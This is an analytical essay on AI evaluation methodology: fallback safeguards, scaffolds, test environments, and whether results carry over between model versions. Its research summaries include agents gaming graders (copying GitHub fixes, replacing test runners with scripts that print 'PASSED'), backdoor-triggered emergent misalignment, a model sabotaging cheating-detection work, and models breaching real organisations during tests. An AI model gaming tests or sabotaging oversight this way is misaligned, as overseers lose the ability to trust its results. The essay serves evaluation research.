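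OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate chapters on capabilities and safeguards, which is a sensible way to organise the evidence. Combining the two to estimate the product's risk takes a judgement about who would attack the product, how long they would persist, and what they would have once they got through. The risk therefore can't be calculated simply by multiplying a number of hours by a success rate.

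### When another model answers

A fallback model complicates the upper-bound argument because the product's safeguards can bring in a second model as well as block requests. The argument then requires that neither model can do the task, and evaluators can't assume that the newer model can do everything the older one can. On AISI's Cooling Tower simulation, the older Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, while the early checkpoints of Mythos 5 never did.

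What happens to a flagged Fable 5 request also depends on where the user sends it. In Anthropic's apps, the request falls back to the latest Opus model and the user is notified. Through the main programming interface, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason, though developers can opt in to the fallback. In some other interfaces, the fallback is automatic and users can't turn it off.

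This affects ordinary benchmark scores as well. Suppose that the main model solves 80 percent of a set of tasks, the fallback model solves 50 percent, and the classifiers flag a fifth of the tasks, which are no harder than the rest. With the fallback on, the product's score is

0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74 percent

The figure is 64 percent with blocking instead, and 80 percent with the classifiers off. All three figures could appear in a table under the same product name. An average also doesn't show which users get worse performance. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complains that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sends the user to Opus 4.8. The fallback model's score may be more useful to a biologist. Since Anthropic defines the fallback as its most recent Opus model, releasing a new Opus changes Fable 5 too.

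An evaluator can at least account for a fallback that the product announces. Fable 5 originally had a less visible safeguard, which made the model less effective on requests to help develop frontier AI. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, drew attention to it on 10 June by linking to a post called *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic replaced the safeguard with a fallback to Opus in a revision of the system card dated 11 June. Anyone who tested the original Fable 5 on such requests could easily have mistaken the safeguard's effect for a limit of the model.

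## How much does the software around the model change the result?

A limit in the evaluators' own software can also look like a limit of the model, which can act only through its scaffold.

### What a scaffold controls

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of language models on medical tasks, divides a scaffold into three procedures, C, U and T. If s stands for the state of the task so far, the scaffold repeats this loop:

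1. C selects from s the text that the model will see, including the instructions, descriptions of the tools, and some or all of the history.
2. The model responds to that text with an action.
3. U carries out the action and updates s.
4. T checks whether to stop.

The model can't use anything that C leaves out, however capable it is.

Rewording a prompt often does little on a short test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, varied the prompt and the randomness setting for an open model, gpt-oss, on 198 science questions. The average score ranged from 74 to 80 percent, a spread that chance alone could explain. On long tasks, a prompt can change how the model works. The prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, includes an instruction to keep a to-do list. In one of METR's (2026) runs of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the model realised at the last step of a four-step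 plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. METR's researcher suspected that the model disliked unchecking finished items.

Extra tools don't always help. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which an agent's success rate rose from 80 to 100 percent after the software company Vercel cut the agent's tools from 15 to 2.

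A long task can produce more text than the model can read at once. The scaffold can then stop, delete the oldest messages, or have the model summarise the history and continue from the summary, which is called compaction. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that stops, with Claude Code and OpenCode, which summarise. With Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent stopped at the limit on 11 of 45 hard programming tasks, while the other two lost at most one task this way. This lowered mini-SWE-agent's score only slightly, because the other scaffolds failed most of the same tasks.

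Scaffolds also differ in how they handle problems. When a single response reached the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. On a larger set of tasks, 34 of OpenCode's attempts with the same model ended in an unfinished response, and 33 of those failed.

Allowing several attempts raises a score without making the model any better. If a model solves a task 20 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in four is

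1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59

The customer benefits only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. That is often easy with a computer program, because tests can check it, but a person who asks for four legal memos may not know which one is right.

The software around a model can limit how long it works on each task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gave every model 50 minutes per programming task. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 of 642 tasks, but the work it had done by then passed on 65 of them. More time could have raised its score by at most 13 tasks, or two percentage points.

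### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 depended far more on the scaffold, because of how the scaffold handled the model's memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 scores and costs for two scaffolds and six levels of reasoning effort.

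| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

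Astra can reason privately before each move. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter also preserves the private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compacts the history when it gets long.

People usually quote the best score in each harness, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, but these come from different effort levels. The harness changed the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by about 80 at low effort. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking into the notes, which survive.

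OpenAI's own figure changed just before the launch. According to Fortune, a draft of the announcement gave 98.6 percent and the published version gave 99.99 percent. OpenAI described such adjustments as normal checking. Since ARC Prize measured 98.6 percent at maximum effort and 99.9 percent at high effort, OpenAI may have switched to the highest-scoring effort level.

ARC Prize uses the Standard result for like-for-like comparisons because every developer's model gets the same minimal interface. The interface provides all the information needed to solve each game, and the model has to decide what to write down. ARC Prize also thinks an artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. That is a reasonable standard for general intelligence, but the conditions may not be typical of a product.

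OpenAI had already objected to the official scaffold in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

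OpenAI says it trains its models with these two settings and uses them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. It has an interest in the higher score, but it should know how its own products work. The Provider Adapter is therefore closer to what a ChatGPT or Codex customer runs. A business that has built its own application without retained reasoning may get a result closer to the Standard one.

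Even the Provider Adapter differs from Codex, which lets the model write and run programs. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, which allows this too. There, Astra wrote a maze solver and other tools for individual games. ARC Prize regards those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the people who set the human baseline could not run code.

Testing two models with different harnesses can make the progress between them look larger than it was. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent spread widely, including in The Next Web's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a large improvement.

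### Comparisons that hold the model fixed

Switching between well-made coding scaffolds usually has a much smaller effect. METR normally measures time horizons with two scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes one action at a time and looks at the result. In Triframe, the model proposes several actions and rates them, and the scaffold carries out the best. Some readers doubted METR's results because they expected commercial coding agents to do better, so in February 2026 METR ran Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe.

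METR resampled the results many times to see how often each product would do better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, so neither had a clear advantage. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent, so it may have been slightly worse, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. METR also considered whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, the units of text that models process, but raising the limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary estimate.

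METR's comparison covers autonomous work, but people often supervise these products as they run. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to save its changes, although there was no user to respond. METR also didn't test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had adapted for Codex, which might have done better in it.

Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds: Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, which few studies of scaffolds do. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13 percent of the tasks. Switching the scaffold also changed 13 percent, and switching the model changed 26 percent.

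No scaffold was best for every model. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average over four models. But with Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below both, probably because of its unfinished responses. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but less than 2 points above it on the larger set.

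The scaffold often affected cost more than success. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest but didn't solve detectably more tasks. *BankerToolBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside programming. On investment-banking tasks, the choice among three scaffolds modestly affected the quality of the work but substantially affected how long it took.

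Dan and colleagues compared three models with public weights in three scaffolds, counting one attempt at each of 642 programming tasks. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The choice of scaffold accounted for 0.3 percent of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, and the choice of model accounted for 2.7 percent. Differences between tasks and between runs accounted for nearly all the rest. These tasks may understate what a scaffold can do, since a model that already solves 96 percent of them has little room to improve.

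Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, among leading models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters more than the model. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of the tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent in Claude Code, while six leading models in the standard scaffold were only 4.9 points apart. Zhang and colleagues accept that an experiment varying both the scaffold and the model could refute their claim by showing that the model made more difference.

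In the comparison by Dan and colleagues, the model seems to matter more than the scaffold, but mainly because Inkling is weaker than the other two models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Those two are closely matched, and for them the scaffold matters about as much as the model. Kimi K3 leads in two scaffolds and GLM-5.3 in the third, though this reversal could be chance, since each score has a standard error of about a point. A change of scaffold can easily reverse the order of two nearly tied models, but this is a weaker claim than that scaffolds generally matter more than models.

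Some controlled studies find that the scaffold has a large effect. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that require skills such as web research and reading files. Starace planned three attempts at each question and completed 5,907 runs. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best and worst scaffolds were 14 points apart on the harder questions, or 28 points after he excluded runs affected by a software fault. But the simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two, so part of the gap may come from the tools rather than from how the scaffolds organised the work.

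Chance also inflates the gap between the best and worst scores, because that gap can never be negative. If three scaffolds were equally good and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would still be about 5 points above the worst on average. Random error of that size could explain GPT-5.5's gaps of 4 and 6 points in Starace's study, but it could hardly explain a gap of 28.

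A poor connection between a scaffold and a benchmark can produce a far larger difference. Liu and Han cite an earlier study in which one scaffold scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection and 73.4 percent with a full one. Evaluators can check the connection by first reproducing a known result, as the Center for AI Safety describes doing with OpenAI's published scores for GPT-5.4 in Codex in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

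The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models depend less on the scaffold. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives some evidence that they do. On SWE-bench Verified, the older GPT-4o scored between 23.2 and 38.8 percent depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2 and 77.6 percent. Starace also predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive, but found that Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than Anthropic's smaller models did on the harder questions, with the faulty runs removed. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the scaffold no longer matters just because the model is new.

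### The test environment

The computers and network the model works on also affect the result, as test equipment does in aviation. If an agent can reach the internet, it may find the answer there. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, in 71 percent of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. Dan and colleagues found a leading model copying solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it had apparently solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

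An agent can also tamper with the computer that grades its work. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, graders ran the tests on the same virtual machine the agent had used. An agent could pass without changing the program it was supposed to repair, by replacing the software that runs the tests with a script that prints "PASSED". Dan and colleagues now apply the agent's changes to a clean copy before grading. This caught models that had forged missing software components and passed on the first machine.

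Testers may also be mistaken about what their environment is connected to. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. PBS reported that the models' task was to find a secret on another machine in a fictional scenario. The company said a "configuration error" had given the models access to the open internet, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026).

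The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six affected. Six runs would hardly change an average score. But the earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic didn't identify any of them until 24 July, the day after it began reviewing transcripts. Until then, a written description of the test would presumably have called the environment isolated, which is why a record of the intended settings has to be checked against what the model actually reached.

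### Equal conditions or the customer's conditions?

Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually sufficient for comparing models, but recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to assess what the most advanced systems can do. Predicting how a particular product will behave requires testing with that product's own scaffold, including any weaknesses.

A product's software can hide differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a common commercial arrangement in which this software, the scaffold, makes every critical decision and the model only fills in slots. Average scores are highest in this arrangement, but the models tie. Differences appear when the model has to do everything itself, although the weakest models then also fail at mechanical work such as copying out the final records. The tie is the relevant result for a customer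 of the commercial product, but a researcher can't use it to find out which model handles errors better.

Giving every model the same scaffold doesn't necessarily treat them equally. METR's preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so using either scaffold for both models would favour one of the models. But if each developer supplies its own scaffold, it can tune that scaffold to the benchmark, and part of the difference between two scores may come from the tuning.

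For their main results, Dan and colleagues ran most Claude models in Claude Code, GPT models in Codex, and several others in mini-SWE-agent. Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent solved 97.5 percent of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved 96.9 percent. These scores help a customer choose between those two combinations, but they don't show which model is better. Dan and colleagues therefore report results for a "system", meaning a model, scaffold and effort level together.

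A standard scaffold also has to stay the same. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A newer model tested afterwards may therefore score higher than an older one partly because of the upgrade.

One set-up can serve both purposes when the scaffold makes no difference, as seems true of Opus 4.5's time horizon, but METR had to test the model in two scaffolds to find that out. ARC Prize now plans to publish separate, labelled results for both of its harnesses, which is the best solution when an evaluator has the resources. But the number of attempts grows quickly. Dan and colleagues needed 5,778 counted attempts to compare three models in three scaffolds, and repeating each once would have doubled that number.

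An evaluator who can test only one set-up should choose it based on the claim the result has to support. The 62.7 percent figure is the one to use for comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. A developer building a game-playing application that preserves Astra's reasoning would do better to start from the Provider Adapter result, then test the application itself.

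## Can a result be carried from one model version to another?

If a developer keeps training a model's weights after a test, the model it releases is different from the one tested, even if the scaffold and safeguards are unchanged. When an aircraft's design changes after a test, engineers can often keep the result by tracing which loads or systems the changed part affects. An AI developer can list the changes to a model just as precisely, but tracing their effects is much harder.

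The developer makes the list by subtracting one file of weights from the other. The list gives every change to the last digit, which no aircraft maker can do, but it explains very little. Further training usually shifts many weights by small amounts, and a single weight can contribute to answers about chemistry, tax law and poetry. An engineer who changes an actuator knows without a calculation that the seat fire tests still apply, but nobody can tell from a list of changed weights which of a model's test results still hold.

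The developer can instead describe what the later training was for, as OpenAI did when it called the last changes to o1 incremental improvements in format and in following instructions. Such a description is useful, but relying on it assumes that training on one subject mainly changes behaviour on that subject, and there are well-documented exceptions.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 short programming exchanges in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, such as answers praising the idea of AI ruling over people, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

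A control experiment shows a further difficulty in reasoning from a description of the training data. The researchers used the same insecure code but had the user explain that it was for a computer security class. A model trained on these exchanges showed almost no misalignment. An inspector who checked only the code would have found no difference between the two training sets.

In another version, the training data contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and almost never when it was absent, so it would have passed a retest that left the phrase out.

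The effect was weaker in the open models the researchers tried, and on a larger set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent instead of 20. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, later got a stronger effect, with up to 40 percent of answers misaligned, by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. They found the effect even in models with half a billion weights. They could also produce it with a rank-1 adapter, a very small addition to a model's weights, so the size of a change in the weights is a poor guide to the size of its effect.

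All these experiments used harmful training data, which a developer wouldn't knowingly add in the last weeks before a release, but something similar can happen by accident. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers described a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks in some of the company's real training environments, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. Its behaviour also got worse in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. The researchers had made cheating more likely by giving the model documents about it and choosing environments they knew to be vulnerable, so 12 percent isn't an estimate for ordinary training. But the change that caused the sabotage was extra programming practice, and a developer could truthfully describe it that way in a release note.

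Fine-tuning a model can weaken its refusals even when the data is harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. They then made 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the responses. The share of harmful responses rose from about 5 to about 32 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from under 1 to about 16 percent for Llama 2. Both models are old, and developers have since had time to make refusals more durable, so the figures may not hold for current products. But the likely mechanism is not specific to these models, because training only for helpfulness rewards compliance without reinforcing refusals.

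### Rounding the weights

Quantization, the rounding of weights to save memory, changes a model without further training. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so rounding from 16 bits to 4 makes many slightly different weights equal.

Ordinary benchmark scores change little when a model is quantized. Kurtic, Marques, Pandit and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran more than half a million evaluations on quantized versions of Llama 3.1. One 8-bit format lost essentially no accuracy, and another lost between 1 and 3 percent.

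Rounding a model's weights to fewer bits can restore knowledge that a developer has tried to remove. "Unlearning" methods train a model to forget particular material, such as copyrighted books. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve their general usefulness retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After their weights were rounded to 4 bits, they retained 83 percent.

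For example, suppose rounding allows only the values 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.42 to 0.44. Both round to 0.4, so rounding undoes the change. Unlearning methods that try to leave the rest of the model intact make small changes like this one, so rounding can bring back much of the original model.

An attacker can also exploit differences between model versions. Egashira, Vero, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, built models that behaved normally at full precision but harmfully once a user quantized them. Testing the published file would not have revealed the harmful behavior.

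### What usually stays the same

Most evidence that results carry over concerns average scores on capability benchmarks. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman et al., 2025) compared 30 benchmarks using 375 open models. It measured a benchmark's noise by how much a model's score varied among the last checkpoints of its training run. This noise was small compared with the differences between models on good benchmarks, but large enough on others to hide real differences. Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints reduced this problem.

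This supports treating nearby checkpoints as similar, but mostly during pre-training, when the model is trained on the same mixture of text from one checkpoint to the next. In the weeks before a release, a developer may introduce a new kind of training, such as practice at refusing requests or using a browser. Checkpoints from before and after such a change may differ even if they are close in time.

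A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After quantization, it gets 50 of those wrong but answers 50 others correctly. Its score is still 70 percent, although 100 results have changed. Dutta, Krishnan, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy Is Not All You Need*, found many such "flips" in compressed models whose accuracy had barely changed. Liu and Han found that some outcomes change even when the same version is tested again, so an evaluator has to compare the number of flips between versions with the number between repeated tests of one version.

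A score may stay the same between versions because it can't rise. On AISI's set of short hacking tasks, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest, even with a limit on how much text it could process. A later checkpoint could be far better at hacking and still score no higher on those six.

Small improvements also add up on long tasks. If a model must complete 32 steps in a row, each with an independent chance q of success, it finishes with probability

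q³²

When q rises from 96.3 to 98.4 percent, the model's completion rate on the long task doubles from about 30 percent to about 60 percent. A benchmark of single steps would show a rise of about two points, which most people would call stable. This is only a rough approximation, because real agents can retry and some steps are much harder than others, but it shows why stable scores on short questions are weak evidence that the result of a long test still holds.

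Together, these findings give a developer a reasonable case for carrying over an average score on short capability tasks after minor further training. The case is weaker for long tasks, and weaker still for refusals and a model's tendency to misbehave, because those properties changed most in the experiments on narrow training.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Researchers have begun to develop something like a difference analysis for weights, based on activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers reported that a pattern of activations associated with toxic characters became stronger in models that narrow training had misaligned, and that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely restore such a model. A developer could in principle compare this pattern in two checkpoints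 before deciding what to retest.

Narrow training affects a model's answers to some questions much more than others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on the evaluation questions, recorded before the narrow training, could predict how well aligned its answers to individual questions would be afterwards. The training also shifted the activations in similar directions for the training prompts and the unrelated evaluation prompts, which may help explain why training on one subject changes answers on another.

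This is encouraging, but a prediction that works across a set of known questions gives much less assurance than an engineer's argument that a changed bracket can't affect a stall. The developer would need to know beforehand which behaviours to look for. Zhang and colleagues also looked for a training schedule that would teach the narrow task equally well with less broad misalignment, but found no strong example. For now, the usual way to find out whether a change in the weights has affected a result is to rerun the test.

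### Three runs in ten, then six

AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. The Last Ones is a 32-step simulated network attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint had completed the same attack in 6 of 10 runs. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, an industrial simulation that the earlier one had failed.

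AISI concluded that later versions of the same model "can also meaningfully change our estimates of frontier capabilities". This is plausible, but the results on The Last Ones alone are weak evidence of an improvement. Out of 20 runs in total, one checkpoint succeeded in three and the other in six. If the two were equally good, chance alone would divide the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. Researchers usually want this figure, the two-sided p-value, to be below 5 percent before they claim a difference.

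A p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that the checkpoints are equally good either. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in success rate, by Newcombe's method, runs from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 60, so the data are compatible with a slightly worse model or a much better one.

Cooling Tower adds some evidence. If AISI also gave the earlier checkpoint ten attempts there, the comparison is 0 of 10 against 3 of 10, with a p-value of about 0.21. The later checkpoint did better in both comparisons, which makes a real improvement more likely than either result does alone. The size of the improvement is still uncertain.

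The comparison also assumes that only the checkpoint changed. In both reports, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on its ranges and ran The Last Ones the same number of times. But AISI doesn't state whether the scaffold, the instructions and the simulated network stayed the same between April and May. There is some reason to ask, because AISI's reported result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones changed. AISI's first report on the model gave it 2 successes in 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's later post gives it 3 in 10 and doesn't explain the change.

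AISI may have repeated or extended some runs, or it may have tested another version. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* calls the OpenAI model in AISI's chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber", which might be a different version or just a loose label. One extra success matters little statistically, but it shows that the published count for a single model name can change within a few weeks for reasons readers can't see.

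The choice of checkpoint also affected the comparison between companies. Axios reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview, with 2 successes to 3. In the May figures, GPT-5.5 has 3 successes and Mythos Preview has 6, so Mythos Preview seems to have a clear lead. Ten runs are too few to settle the ranking in either case. The newer checkpoint is more relevant to Anthropic's partners, since The Decoder reports that they received it too.

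### How many runs would show that nothing changed?

A developer who wants to keep an old result has to show that the new version is close enough to the old one. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a very small test will almost never find one. If it were, a developer could more easily declare two versions equivalent by testing less.

An equivalence test removes this advantage. The evaluator first chooses the largest difference that would be acceptable, called the margin, and then tries to rule out anything larger. For safety, often only a rise in a dangerous ability matters. Suppose that both versions really succeed at a rate p, and the evaluator wants to rule out a rise of d or more. The approximate number of runs needed for each version is

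n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

The two z values come from the normal distribution and set the risks of error. With z₁ at 1.645, an evaluator has a 5 percent chance of wrongly ruling out the rise if the new version really is better by d. With z₂ at 0.842, the test has an 80 percent chance of ruling out the rise if the versions really are equal. For a true rate of 30 percent and a margin of 10 points, this gives

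(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.1² ≈ 260

So the evaluator needs about 260 runs of each version, or 520 in total, compared with AISI's 20. At up to 100 million tokens per run, that could come to 52 billion tokens. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed. The table gives approximate numbers for a true rate of 30 percent and the same risks of error. The last column is for an evaluator who also wants to rule out an equally large fall in the rate.

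| Margin | Runs per version to rule out a rise | Runs per version to rule out a rise or a fall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 65 | 90 |
| 10 points | 260 | 360 |
| 5 points | 1,040 | 1,440 |

Detecting a large difference takes far fewer runs. If the two Mythos checkpoints had true success rates of 30 and 60 percent, 40 to 50 runs of each would probably be enough to show that they differed.

A thorough retest can't make up for a small original test. When the two versions have different numbers of runs, n₁ and n₂, the evaluator needs

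1/n₁ + 1/n₂ ≤ 2/n

For n = 260, the right-hand side is 1/130. If the original test had only 10 runs, 1/n₁ alone is 1/10, so no number of runs of the new version can satisfy the condition. If the original test had 200 runs, about 370 runs of the new version would satisfy it. A developer that expects to keep training a model after an important test would therefore benefit from doing more runs in that test than it needs at the time, or from keeping the old checkpoint available for more runs.

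Evaluators can also get more information from each run. AISI records how many of the 32 steps a model completes, and the earlier Mythos checkpoint averaged 22. If this number varied between runs with a standard deviation of 8 steps, ruling out a rise of 3.2 steps, a tenth of the total, would take about 77 runs per version instead of 260. However, average progress doesn't measure how often a model finishes the attack, which may be the main concern for someone worried about a complete takeover.

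On tests with many short questions, the evaluator can give both versions the same questions and compare the results question by question. If the versions get different results on 10 percent of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference in their scores is at most one percentage point. This is one reason it is much easier to show that results are stable on a question-and-answer benchmark than on a simulated cyberattack.

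### When developers test again

No developer runs its full set of tests on every checkpoint, so each needs a rule for when an old assessment no longer applies. The most explicit procedure among three leading developers is in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). Google makes a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version if that version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if this could materially undermine the reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

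Google runs what it calls a "material capability change assessment" on various checkpoints after a round of post-training to decide whether more extensive testing is needed. The assessment considers the model's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. It may also include a lighter version of Google's tests for dangerous abilities. This is a sensible way to screen for changes in capability. But a model that has started to give misaligned answers, or begun to comply with some requests it used to refuse, could still pass a screening based on general benchmarks.

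Google also tries to account for models improving between full assessments. It sets "alert thresholds" below the level it considers critical, so that a model should trigger an alert before a later version can reach that level. Google calls this gap a safety buffer and can test more often if progress makes it too small. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges it still far from the critical level, Google may change the threshold. Changing it is reasonable if it was badly placed, but Google gives no figure for the buffer, so outsiders can't tell whether it was ever large enough.

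OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Examples include every frontier model, incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", and significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as publishing its weights or letting customers train it further.

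That last example is partly circular, since the developer has to test an update to discover an unexpected increase. This matters more because OpenAI ordinarily requires no further safety measures for fine-tuned or quantized versions of a model that has stayed below the "High" threshold, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. The evidence supports OpenAI on the average scores of quantized models, but not on refusals after fine-tuning or on knowledge that a developer has tried to remove. The exemption doesn't apply to versions of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI placed above the High threshold in *Path to Astra*.

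OpenAI has since moved towards testing behaviour during training. In August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would extend the framework and that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by graded attempts, while it studied smaller runs. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass a safety review to move from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another to reach the public. Repeated reviews reduce the amount of change between the version tested and the version to which the result is applied. Results from the smaller runs are harder to carry over, because OpenAI has to assume that they also apply to a much larger run.

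Anthropic once used numerical triggers to decide when to reassess a model, but later dropped them. An earlier version of its policy called for a full assessment after three months of improvements in post-training, or after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", meaning training computation adjusted for better algorithms. The policy also said that a model showing no warning signs should be at least a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a dangerous level. Reassessing after a fourfold increase would therefore leave a buffer of 6/4, or a factor of 1.5.

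Anthropic couldn't measure the sixfold buffer. In October 2024, it admitted in its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) that it hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin. Its techniques couldn't make such predictions confidently, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. It dropped the sixfold figure and extended the three months to six, saying that frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time for thorough testing.

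A rule that requires retesting only above a certain amount of computation can also miss changes that matter. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 short examples, a tiny fraction of the text in its original training, so no plausible compute threshold would have required a retest.

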